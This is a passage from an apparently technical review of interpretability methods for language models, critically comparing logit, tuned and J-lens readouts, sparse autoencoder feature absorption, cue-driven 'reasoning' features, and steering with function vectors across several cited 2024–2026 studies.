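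One example uses the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst". With the logit lens, related words appear only from layer 9. With the tuned lens, "worst" is fifth on one list at layer 3, and "opposite" is first on a list at layer 5, which Oskin interprets as a step that looks for an antonym. The comparison is biased toward the tuned lens, because Oskin read the logit lens only at the final position but, for the tuned lens, chose the position with the most relevant list at each block. Some of the six-layer gain could come from having more lists to choose from.

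### How many units carry a computation

Removing any one "A and B" unit from the model had almost no effect on its predictions. Removing all of them, in every layer, raised the prediction error by 0.65 nats, which roughly halves the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token. These results could mean that the layer holds many copies of each computation, so losing one has little effect, or that each computation is spread over many units that each contribute little.

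Oskin separated the explanations with an experiment on rank. For one layer, the combined output of the "A and B" units can be written as a matrix $C$, with one row for each token of text and 768 columns. An approximation $C_r$ has rank $r$ if every row is a combination of the same $r$ directions. Oskin removed the units' output, added back $C_r$, and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned:

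$$R(r) = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_r}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error. If the layer computes four things in hundreds of copies, four directions should restore nearly everything. If it computes many different things, accuracy should return only as $r$ grows.

At layer 0, rank 4 restored 95% of the effect. Each of the four computations had about 180 copies, and a single unit's activation could reproduce any of them with a correlation above 0.9. At layers 9 and 10, restoring 95% of the effect required a rank of about 256. Each computation there used 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit reached a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.7.

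The experiment also showed that the strongest activity can contribute little to accuracy. In every layer, a single direction accounted for 74 to 90% of the variance in the units' combined output, and one unit was enough to reproduce that direction. But at layer 10, adding back only that direction restored 3.7% of the lost accuracy. Oskin first tried to interpret the units by looking at the strongest activations, and found only this direction, which had no clear meaning.

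A layer with 256 concepts, each on its own unit, would also need a rank of 256, so a high rank doesn't prove that any one concept is distributed over units. Better evidence for distribution is that no single unit closely reproduced the computations in the late layers. That evidence is weaker if the directions don't correspond to single concepts. A direction that summarises variation in a layer's output may mix several concepts, each with its own unit, and would then appear to need many units.

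A test with labelled examples avoids this difficulty because it starts from a known concept. Oskin labelled tokens by five surface properties and compared how well each property was detected by the best single "A and B" unit at layer 10 and by the best weighted sum of all such units in that layer. The scores are AUCs on held-out text.

| Property of the token | Best single unit | Weighted sum of all units |
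|---|---|---|
| Newline | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Punctuation | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Start of a word | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Capitalised word | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The single unit scored slightly higher than the weighted sum for newlines and digits. The sum could have matched that unit by giving the others zero weight, so its lower score probably reflects overfitting. For the other three properties, the sum scored 5 to 7 points higher. One unit therefore contains most of the information about each property found in the layer's units, though neither method was very accurate for capitalised words.

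Oskin contrasts these properties with a computation that seems to mark the boundaries of clauses and sentences. It is active on words such as "But", "If" and "When" and on the punctuation around reported speech. It is spread over 21 units, none of which reproduces it alone, and it has a small but measurable effect on the model's predictions. Its output is spread almost evenly over the vocabulary. If this description is right, a search of either single units or top-ten token lists would miss the clause boundary.

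Oskin concludes more generally that the model represents token-like features in single units and distributes abstract concepts across units, but the evidence for each came from a different procedure. For the surface properties, Oskin started with labels and looked for units that matched them. The clause-boundary computation was first identified as a direction in the layer's output, and Oskin inferred its meaning from the tokens on which it was active. Oskin didn't test any abstract concept against labels. An easy way to do so would be to label the clause boundaries in a text and compare the best single unit with the weighted sum. If the single unit scored 0.86, clause boundaries would be no more distributed than punctuation.

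The results also come from one training run of one small, unusual architecture. Oskin considers it plausible that ordinary transformers are organised similarly, and one comparison suggests that they may spread their computations even more. When a conventional model predicted "than" after the text "The cat is much bigger", about 1,200 components effectively contributed to the prediction, compared with about 31 in the readable model. That number fell to about 15 after Oskin added a penalty that discouraged units from being active at the same time. Oskin reports that, with the penalty, editing a concept meant changing one unit instead of a group of 562 (the median), but also states that the penalty did not concentrate the concepts themselves. The number of units involved therefore seems to depend partly on how the model was trained, not only on how abstract the concept is.

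### When a specific feature takes over a general one

Sparse autoencoders are meant to gather a concept that a model spreads over many units into a single feature, so that a researcher can track the concept by watching when that feature is active. But *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a task with known answers to show that the autoencoder's training can leave gaps.

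The task was to identify the first letter of a word. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, a few solved examples and an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:". They trained a linear probe for each letter on the hidden states at the word itself. For comparison, they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the same model, and picked the feature whose direction was closest to each probe's.

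No autoencoder matched the probes. Autoencoders that allowed few active features per token tended to produce letter features with few false alarms but many missed words, and those that allowed more tended to do the reverse.

One feature at layer 3 looked like a good detector for words that start with S. It was active on "snake", "soggy", "steam", "soccer" and "sax", but not on "short", even though the probe could classify "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Another feature, which was active on variants of the word "short", represented its first letter instead. This feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, compared with 0.52 for the main S feature. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

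Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the model relied on this contribution. They measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other letters:

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \ne y} g[l]$$

where $g$ is the model's list of final scores and $y$ is the correct letter. Removing the "short" feature lowered $m$ far more than removing any other feature. When they first took the probe's direction out of the "short" feature, removing what was left no longer had a significant effect. The feature was therefore telling the rest of the model that the word starts with S, even though its label would be "short".

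They call this feature absorption and argue that it probably follows from the penalty that keeps features sparse. Suppose, as a simplified case, that the hidden state for "short" is $s + w$, where $s$ stands for starting with S, $w$ stands for the word itself, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction would rebuild the state with two activations of 1, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature along $(s+w)/\sqrt{2}$ can rebuild it just as accurately with one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the combined feature for "short" and leaves the general feature for words without a feature of their own.

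Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder divides a concept into recognisable parts. For example, one of the autoencoders had separate features for words that start with a capital L and a lowercase l. A researcher who finds both can still detect every word that starts with L. Absorption leaves exceptions that seem arbitrary, and the usual way of labelling a feature, by listing the words that activate it most strongly, doesn't reveal them. The list for the S feature would contain only words that start with S, and nobody would notice that "short" was missing.

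The experiments covered autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Absorption was more common in the wider and sparser ones, and Chanin and colleagues concluded that adjusting size or sparsity would not remove it. Their results show that an inactive feature is weak evidence that a concept is absent, even when the feature seems to have a clear meaning. The measurements come from one spelling task, one model and autoencoders released in 2024, so they don't show how often absorption affects concepts such as deception, or how it affects newer autoencoders.

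### Features that respond to a cue

An active feature can be misleading too. Researchers who want to know how models reason often look for features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. Reasoning text also contains more words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that detects only those words would pass this test. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, examined how often this happens. The paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

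They first selected features by the usual method. They ran 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts through a model, in pieces of at most 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece. They then compared the two groups using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, and generally kept the 100 features with the largest values.

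Next, they found the words that activated each candidate feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. In the simplest version, they added three tokens to a 64-token piece of text. They tried eight ways of inserting words or short phrases and classified each feature by the strongest result. The table shows the percentage of candidate features in each class for four of their 22 configurations.

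| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Large effect ($d \ge 0.8$) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | Mathematics | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General questions | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-2B, a middle layer | General questions | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

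Ma and colleagues report that 45 to 90% of the candidates became active when they inserted these words. That range covers their 14 main configurations and counts small, medium and large effects together. Across all 22 configurations, the range is 43 to 96%. "Became active" is also a strong term for a small effect. If the scores are normally distributed, a $d$ of 0.2 corresponds to an AUC of only 0.56, whereas a $d$ of 0.8 corresponds to 0.71. The share of candidates with large effects is 23 to 66% in the main configurations and 1 to 8% in the two Gemma 2 models.

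Taking the best of eight results inflates the effect sizes slightly, but not enough to explain them. With 500 texts in each group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so even the small effects would rarely occur by chance. The lack of a control with random words is a bigger problem. Inserting any unrelated words disrupts a text, and Ma and colleagues don't report testing how much disruption alone raises the activations.

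In the Gemma-3-12B configuration in the table, the candidates' average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on real reasoning, so the inserted words almost closed the gap between the averages for ordinary text and real reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, which suggests a weaker effect in the typical case.

Many features hardly responded to inserted words. Ma and colleagues took 248 of these from the main configurations and asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each one detected, then write two types of counterexample. A text without reasoning counted if it reached at least half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase of a reasoning text counted if it stayed below 5%. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each type.

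None of the 248 features met the paper's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. One responded to words such as "separately" and "individually" in a series of steps, whether the text was about multiplying numbers or packing china, which is good evidence that it tracks a way of writing. However, such a demanding search might find a few exceptions to any feature, even one that most researchers would accept as genuine. Some paraphrases may also have removed the reasoning along with the style. For example, one describes using patterns such as powers of ten to make multiplying large numbers easier, but doesn't apply the method.

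Ma and colleagues selected candidate reasoning features separately with mathematical problems and with general questions. For the same model and layer, the two lists of 100 features had only 11 to 32 in common. A general reasoning feature should appear on both lists, so most of the candidates seem to depend on the texts used to select them.

They also increased three of the features while Gemma-3-12B answered test questions. They describe the overall effect as minimal or slightly harmful, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6% for the three features. The lowest score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the intervention may have damaged the model's output in general. This small test is weak evidence about whether the features represent reasoning.

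### Why a cue can hide a distributed concept

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for sparse autoencoders to pick up cues. In their simplified model, the hidden state for a reasoning text is

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait" and $g$ is random variation spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The variation stands for the many ways in which a text can express the same reasoning. They assume that the autoencoder already has a feature for every direction, all perpendicular to one another, so that any loss must come from the sparsity penalty.

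With the penalty $\lambda$, the best activation for each feature is the state's extent $x$ along its direction, reduced in size by $\lambda/2$ and set to zero if it is smaller than that:

$$z = \text{sign}(x)\,\max(|x| - \lambda/2,\; 0)$$

The cue loses little if $a$ is large. The variation has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ along each direction, so most of it falls below the cutoff. For example, let $a = b = 1$, so that the cue and the variation are equally large in the original state. Let $\lambda = 0.4$, and let the variation cover 100 directions. The cue's activation is then 0.8. A typical coordinate of the variation is 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, and the autoencoder keeps only about 1% of the variation's squared length.

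In this model, the autoencoder makes both errors. Its active feature responds to "wait" and could falsely indicate that the language model is reasoning, while almost all the features that carry the rest of the concept are inactive. A probe on the original hidden state could still use the discarded variation if it differed systematically between reasoning texts and other texts. The assumptions favour this result, because a trained autoencoder learns its own directions and might find one that combines much of the spread component. Ma and colleagues present the model as a motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how training works.

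Their negative results fit this account, but they would also fit a model that doesn't represent reasoning as a general concept. The tests examined features one at a time, and Ma and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that information about reasoning is spread over many features or encoded nonlinearly. The experiments therefore show that the candidates were poor detectors of reasoning, but not that the model lacks a representation of it.

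### Features that detect and features that produce

A feature's label, even a clear one, may describe either what activates the feature or what the feature makes the model write. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often the two agree for features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens each feature most strongly promotes.

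A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that also appear on that list. To calculate the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly increased the feature. They then measured the change in

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token from the feature's list, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A high output score means that the feature makes the model produce a word on its own list.

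Few features scored high on both measures. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the middle layers, both scores tended to be low, so the listed words described neither what activated a typical feature nor what it made the model write.

However, the input score counts only exact matches between two lists of tokens, so it doesn't measure whether a feature responds to a concept. One feature at layer 22 promoted "hair" and had an input score of zero, but a feature with that score could still be active on phrases such as "she brushed her", where hair is clearly relevant. The results therefore show that the words that activate a feature seldom match the words it promotes, but not that models always use separate features to detect a concept and to produce it.

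A low output score also doesn't prove that a feature has no effect. A feature at layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an output score near zero. When Arad and colleagues increased it strongly, the model kept repeating "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. The output score missed this effect because it does not count the word that usually follows "primary". The few features with high scores on both measures often behaved similarly. One at layer 18 had "contact" at the top of its list, and increasing it made the model write about "lenses".

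The distinction does help in choosing features for steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31 of the larger model without selecting features. Selecting features with high output scores raised these results to 0.546 and 0.470, or by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. Even without selection, their results were higher than the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench had reported for sparse autoencoders.

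Oskin also found that, in the readable model, units whose output decoded to a recognisable word were, if anything, worse places to make a precise edit, because changing them disturbed more of the model's other predictions. Precise edits were more likely at units that were active rarely and decisively. A clear name is therefore a poor guide to which unit or feature a researcher should change.

Ranking features by how closely their activity follows a behaviour isn't reliable either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested this common approach across several steering methods and tasks and found that the top-ranked features were not the best choice. Features whose directions resembled a trained probe's tended to steer about equally well. The paper suggests including features that result from splitting, since the top-ranked feature may carry only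 part of the concept.

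## Experiments that compare several readouts on the same task

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared steering with several readouts on the same tasks to measure how often steering makes a model give answers that its token lists never showed. Such cases suggest, but may not establish, that the lists missed those answers.

### Steering and decoding with function vectors

Nadaf steered with function vectors. A function vector is the average difference between a model's hidden states with and without worked examples of a task:

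$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{with examples}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{without examples}}\big]$$

If the task is to name capitals, a prompt with examples lists five countries with their capitals and then asks about a sixth. The prompt without examples asks only about the sixth. Nadaf averaged over 15 prompts of each kind at the last token, then added a multiple of $v_\ell$ at the last token of new prompts without examples.

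The study covered 12 tasks, including antonyms, plurals, capital cities, the colours of objects and the first letters of words. Each task had eight templates, which for capital cities included "The capital of {X} is" and "capital({X}) =". The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

Steering worked well on many tasks. Average accuracy was 82 to 98% for past tenses and 85 to 100% for plurals, depending on the model. The vectors also worked on templates other than the one they came from. On base Llama, for example, antonym vectors reached 74% both on their own template and on the others. The vectors therefore seem to carry something general about the task, not just the wording of a prompt.

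Nadaf then applied the logit lens to the states of unsteered prompts without examples. A task counted as decodable if the first token of the correct answer was among the top ten for more than 10% of prompts at the best layer. It counted as steerable if steering accuracy exceeded 10%. With 12 tasks and six models, there were 72 cases:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens shows the answer | 58 | 3 |
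| Logit lens does not show it | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had predicted the opposite imbalance, with answers that the lens could find but steering could not produce.

The size of the imbalance depends on the scoring. Nadaf defines a task as steerable by its average accuracy over the eight templates. However, the published counts match the accuracy of the best template, while the lens scores are averages. Applying the stated rule to the paper's figures gives nine cases that are steerable but not decodable and eight of the reverse. Three of those eight involve reversing the sentiment of a phrase, which Nadaf scored differently with the lens, by whether the state leaned towards positive or negative words. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a 10% threshold means little for that task. Without it, the counts are nine and five, a much smaller imbalance than ten to three.

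### The other decoders and the two counts of gaps

A logit lens can fail because an earlier layer uses different coordinates, so Nadaf also tried a restricted tuned lens, which could rescale and shift each coordinate of the state but could not mix them. It closed only one of 14 gaps, the first-letter task on instruction-tuned Llama, where accuracy rose from 5% to 13%. The restriction makes this negative result weaker, because testing a lens that can't rotate the state doesn't rule out that the answer lies in rotated coordinates. Nadaf argues that the restriction makes the result stronger.

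The 14 gaps are four more than the ten in the table, with one extra each on base Llama, instruction-tuned Mistral and both versions of Gemma. The sentiment task probably explains the difference. If the tuned-lens test scored that task by its first token, like all the others, it would no longer count as decodable on those four models. Nadaf names it as a gap only for instruction-tuned Gemma, but this reclassification accounts for all the differences between the two sets of totals.

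For the ten original gaps, Nadaf also trained a small nonlinear probe on the unsteered states and tested it on inputs it had not seen in training. A control probe, trained on shuffled answers, estimated how much accuracy could come from guessing common answers. The main probe closed five of the gaps by reaching at least 10% accuracy and beating the control by at least five percentage points.

### Whether the answers were already there

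Steering can succeed even if the answer was not in the original state. The steering vector comes from prompts with examples and may carry an instruction such as "name the capital". Later layers could then compute an answer that the model would not otherwise have computed.

Several of Nadaf's results support this. When he projected the vectors themselves onto the vocabulary, the top 50 tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber". On average, fewer than 4% of these tokens matched a correct answer, even though some of the vectors steered with over 90% accuracy. The vectors steered best at early layers, and answers that became readable typically did so 12 layers after the best layer for steering.

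The logit lens may also have been right about most of the ten cases. At the last layer it gives the model's actual output, so if it fails at every layer, the unsteered model was not about to write the answer. The table compares the lens results with the unsteered model's accuracy. All figures are percentages. The steering figures are for the best template, and the lens and probe figures are the shares of prompts with the answer in the top ten.

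| Model and task | Unsteered answers | Logit lens | Steered answers | Probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capital | 8 | 6 | 88 | 40 | 13 |
| Llama base, category | 4 | 2 | 40 | 44 | 18 |
| Llama base, first letter | 17 | 0 | 46 | 33 | 31 |
| Llama base, colour | 3 | 2 | 48 | 82 | 88 |
| Llama instruct, first letter | 27 | 5 | 96 | 49 | 31 |
| Gemma instruct, first letter | 41 | 8 | 100 | 91 | 35 |
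| Gemma instruct, colour | 6 | 6 | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Mistral instruct, capital | 2 | 6 | 54 | 12 | 1 |
| Mistral instruct, colour | 2 | 7 | 88 | 88 | 99 |
| Mistral instruct, synonym | 9 | 9 | 44 | 5 | 4 |

In the seven cases that don't involve first letters, the unsteered model gave the right answer at most 9% of the time, so the lens's output matched its behaviour. In the first-letter cases, Nadaf searched the lens's list for the bare letter, but a model that writes a letter after a space usually uses another token that includes the space, so the search could have missed it. Steering accuracy on this task may also be too high, because any answer containing the expected text counted as correct. For example, a model that repeated "apple" would have been marked correct when the expected answer was "a".

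Of these tests, only the probe could show that the unsteered states contained the answers. By the definition of a missed concept, then, only the five gaps it closed are candidates: capitals on base Llama and instruction-tuned Mistral, categories on base Llama, and first letters on instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma.

None of these results is secure. The probe found first letters on Gemma very reliably, but the lens may have shown the same letters with a space in front. On Mistral, 12% accuracy is about two of the 18 or so countries in the test set. The result for capitals on base Llama is larger but puzzling, because training never rewards the probe for producing the first token of a capital it hasn't seen. Its successes probably come from capitals that share a first token with one in the training set. The result for categories on base Llama is perhaps the most convincing, since many words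 share a category and a probe can learn what they have in common. But the probe might be grouping similar animals itself, even if the model never computed "animal".

The other five cases aren't evidence that the answers were absent, either. The colour task had only about eight possible answers, so a top-ten list could include all of them whatever the state contained, and no probe could have beaten the control by much. On tasks in which nearly every input has its own answer, the probe failed even when the logit lens could read the answer. On instruction-tuned Gemma, the logit lens showed the correct plural for 90% of words and the probe for none. The synonym task may have the same problem. Nadaf's description of these cases as invisible to every decoder is therefore true of the decoders he tried, but it is weak evidence about what the states contain.

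The token lists in Nadaf's study may miss the concept of the task itself. The vector for past tenses reliably changes behaviour, but its list of tokens doesn't seem to name the task. This is based only on the examples in the paper, because Nadaf measured how many listed tokens were correct answers, not how many were words such as "past" or "verb". A list from the J-lens would be a useful comparison, since the logit lens is weakest at the early layers where these vectors work best.

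The results after steering are harder to interpret. On base Llama, a vector added at layer 4 led the model to name 88% of capitals correctly, but the logit lens showed at most 8% of them at any later layer. Nadaf suggests that the vector redirects attention or changes the feed-forward blocks without making the answer readable. That can't be the whole explanation, because any effect on the output must appear in the last layer's scores. The capital may have come after the first generated token, or the lens score may have counted the wrong version of the token. On Mistral, the same measurement gave the expected result, with steering raising the lens's accuracy on colours from 1% to 92%.

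### Steering towards an answer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that logit-lens accuracy predicted steering well, which seems to contradict Nadaf. Across 24 families of prompts with two possible answers each, the rank correlation between a family's best lens accuracy and the strength of steering was 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model. The lens could detect continents, and they were easy to steer, but it barely detected whether a number was odd or even, and steering had almost no effect on that.

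The two studies used different vectors. This one averaged the states for prompts with a chosen answer, such as "Paris", and subtracted the average for prompts with other answers. This vector points towards the answer, so it makes sense that it works best where the unembedding can already decode answers. On Gemma-2-2B, that was only in the late layers. The logit lens decoded no correct answers in the first 16 layers, and adding the vector at the middle layer had no effect. An instruction needs later layers to carry it out, which may be why Nadaf's vectors worked best in early layers. A logit lens failure can therefore predict that steering towards a particular word will fail, but other kinds of steering may still work.

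In the same study, a small trained network placed before the unembedding found the next item in sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" from layer 1, while the lens needed 19 layers. A tuned lens shortened such delays by only two to five layers, so the early layers' different coordinates explain only part of the delay. However, the trained network could itself have learned that Thursday follows Wednesday. At layer 1, that seems more plausible than the model having already finished the task.

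On the five main tasks, the lens showed the correct answer for 47 to 95% of the prompts that Gemma answered correctly and for at most 17% of those Gemma got wrong. This is a reason to check the model's own accuracy before attributing an apparent miss to the lens.

### How the choice of lens changes the reading

Changing only the lens gives stronger evidence that the original lens missed something. The R-lens changes the J-lens's derivatives because errors may build up as the derivatives pass backwards through many layers. It treats the rescaling factor as a constant and replaces the slope of each unit's nonlinearity with a simpler factor. Where a feed-forward block multiplies two quantities, the R-lens splits the credit evenly between them.

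In one example, a prompt contained the misspelling "aganst". The R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, but the J-lens never surfaced it at that position. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens's advantage reportedly grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models. On 30 questions that required an intermediate step, removing the R-lens's direction for the intermediate concept reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens's or the logit lens's on nearly every model. The better readouts therefore seem to involve content that the models use. In most cases the J-lens found the same concept at a later layer, so the R-lens's practical benefit is greatest for tracing when a concept appears.

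Comparisons of this kind need a check on which tokens the readouts list. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes an attempt to improve the J-lens by keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in its matrix. The modified lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, while the original had won at none. But its top five tokens were only commas, spaces and similar filler, and only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 test prompts, so the lens had scored better even though its output was almost the same for every text.

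The choice also matters for sparse autoencoder features. A feature's logit-lens list captures only its direct effect on the token scores. Later layers also read the feature and add something in response. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, include these indirect effects:

$$s = W_U\left[\prod_{k>\ell}(I+J_k)\right]v$$

Here $v$ is the feature's direction and $J_k$ describes how layer $k$'s computation responds to a small change in its input. With only one later layer, the expression becomes $W_Uv + W_UJv$. The logit lens keeps only the first term. Query Lens resembles the J-lens, but it calculates the derivatives for a reference input instead of averaging them over many prompts.

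For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the logit lens returned tokens such as "resil", "soDeliveryDate", "ried" and "ecology", while Query Lens returned "forestry", "deforestation" and "WWF". A label based on the feature's direct effect, which the logit lens measures, would have missed the environmental theme almost completely.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the new lists also predicted behaviour. They increased each feature after 100 neutral openings, found the 25 tokens whose rank rose most, and counted how many were in the method's list of 25. The new lists raised the average overlap from 12.6% to 15.2% on GPT-2 Small and from 6.1% to 10.6% on the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3. The gains on two larger models were only one or two percentage points. So the indirect effects matter, but even the new lists contained fewer than four of the 25 tokens that a typical feature promoted.

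The method improved results more on the input side. Lee and colleagues took the direction that a feature reads, rather than the one it writes, and traced it back to the input tokens. For GPT-2 Small, the resulting list contained 39% of the tokens that most strongly activated a feature in real sentences, compared with 12% for the usual logit-lens list. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 22% and 4%. Arad and colleagues had found that the words a feature promotes seldom match the words that activate it, and these results suggest that researchers should use a separate list for each.

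### Lenses fitted on different languages

The text used to fit a J-lens or a tuned lens can change which words it lists, and even the language of those words. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted lenses on text in different languages and applied them to the same hidden states. On Ministral-3-8B, J-lenses fitted on English and on Chinese gave different top tokens for every prompt at one layer. Refitting a lens on other text in the same language changed the top token for at most 10% of prompts at that layer. On Qwen3.5-9B, English and German J-lenses gave different top tokens for up to 87% of prompts.

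The J-lens averages a state's effects over a set of prompts, and in Chinese text a state that represents a bank may make the Chinese word for "bank" more likely. Both lists could therefore be accurate, each for the kind of text its lens was fitted on. But researchers have used the language of these tokens as evidence that models "think in English", and He and colleagues' results show that the language may come partly from the lens. The same problem affects an auditor who searches for an English word in a list from a lens fitted on another language.

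To see what such lists have in common, He and colleagues split the unembedding itself into features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its rows, so that each token's direction becomes

$$w_t = \mu + \sum_i z_{t,i}\,d_i + r_t$$

where $\mu$ is the average row, $d_i$ is the direction of a feature, $z_{t,i}$ is how much of it token $t$ contains, and $r_t$ is what the features fail to reproduce. Taking the inner product with a state splits the token's score into one contribution per feature, plus the contributions of the average and the remainder. Words for the same thing in two languages can share a feature even though they have separate rows.

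*Sparse Readout Prism* reports that at one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the same feature contributed most to the top token of both the English and German lenses on 81% of prompts. For the English and Chinese lenses on Ministral, the figure was up to 78%. Comments posted with an earlier version of the paper reported 77 of 80 prompts (96%), so the revised result is less striking. The earlier abstract also called the method independent of any corpus, but the revised training procedure includes a term calculated on English text, which could make the features fit English words better than others. A shared feature also doesn't prove that two token lists express exactly the same concept.

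The method also shows that a list of tokens can contain the right word without identifying which concept it stands for. "Bug" has the same row whether it means an insect or a software fault, so its score can't distinguish the two, but different features contribute to that score in different contexts. He and colleagues used eight features for each meaning to predict the meaning of 20 ambiguous words. On Qwen3.5-2B, their accuracy averaged over the meanings was 90%, compared with 41% after shuffling the training labels and 96% for a classifier that used the full state.

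The features are only an approximation. For the six models in the main comparison, they reproduced 72 to 81% of the tested score differences with the correct sign and an error below half the true value. When the researchers replaced the whole unembedding of one Gemma 4 model with its reconstruction, the top token stayed the same for only 33% of states.

### What the scores reveal without naming it

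A list can also contain information that none of its words express. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured this in *What do your logits know?*, using models that take both images and text. They showed each model a picture and asked for a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", to whether it contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. The picture also shows details the answer doesn't need, such as the sphere's size and material and its surroundings.

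They tested three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters on 2,400 computer-generated scenes, each with three to ten objects, and on a set of ordinary photographs. They trained linear probes to recover details of the picture from three kinds of data, and also tried small nonlinear probes on the tuned lens. They kept all queries about one picture in the same data split, so the probes could not succeed by memorising pictures.

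| Data given to the probe | What the probe could recover |
|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | Nearly everything about the scene, though the object's position was harder |
| Tuned-lens scores of "yes" and "no" at every layer | Much of the same information, including details outside the question |
| Final scores of "yes" and "no" | Mainly things that affect the answer, such as noise in the picture |
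| Final scores of a larger set of tokens | The object's unmentioned size and material, and some information about other objects |

The number of scores matters in this comparison. For two tokens in a model with 32 layers, Fedzechkina and colleagues compared the 64 tuned-lens scores with 64 final scores. The two sets were about equally informative about the object in the question, but the tuned-lens scores revealed more about the background. Much of the information about the object therefore reaches the model's output, while more of the information about the background is lost before then.

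The probes could detect these details without a token such as "metal" appearing near the top of a list, because they used the exact scores of a fixed set of tokens, chosen because each scored highly on at least some training pictures. A slightly higher score for one form of "yes" and a slightly lower score for another could together indicate metal, although neither word is related to metal. This is a practical counterpart to the algebra of the full list, and it works with far fewer scores than the state has dimensions.

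## Benchmarks for concepts whose names take several tokens

The sphere's material could in principle have appeared in a word list, because "metal" is normally a single token, but "black hole" could not have appeared as a single entry, because the vocabulary has no token for the whole phrase.

### What single tokens can't express

The J-lens scores each token separately, so the entry "black" could refer to a black hole or to black coffee. Other entries, such as "gravity" or "cup", may help, but the reader then has to work out the concept from several entries.

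An obvious remedy is to add the directions of the tokens in the phrase. But the score of a sum is only the sum of the scores:

$$\langle d(\text{black}) + d(\text{hole}),\, h\rangle = \langle d(\text{black}),\, h\rangle + \langle d(\text{hole}),\, h\rangle$$

Adding the token vectors loses their order, so "hole black" gets the same vector as "black hole". The sum also gives no information beyond the two tokens' separate scores. A state about a black coat with a hole in it could score as high as a state about a black hole.

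The J-lens splits "prompt injection" into two entries, and it may show more abstract concepts only diffusely. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that this limit explains some of its failed swaps. Most failures occurred when the original concept's token direction was not strongly active, which could happen if the model was representing the concept along a direction that doesn't match any single token. The J-lens's list of tokens also doesn't show how the entries relate. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear without any sign that "eight" describes the legs.

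The same paper gives an arithmetic example. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed "doubled" as the model went from 21 to 42. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, the correct result for tripling. The lens showed no entry for the final step, adding 7. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may also have partly fused "add 7" into a single operation, which the lens could not show because no token means "add 7".

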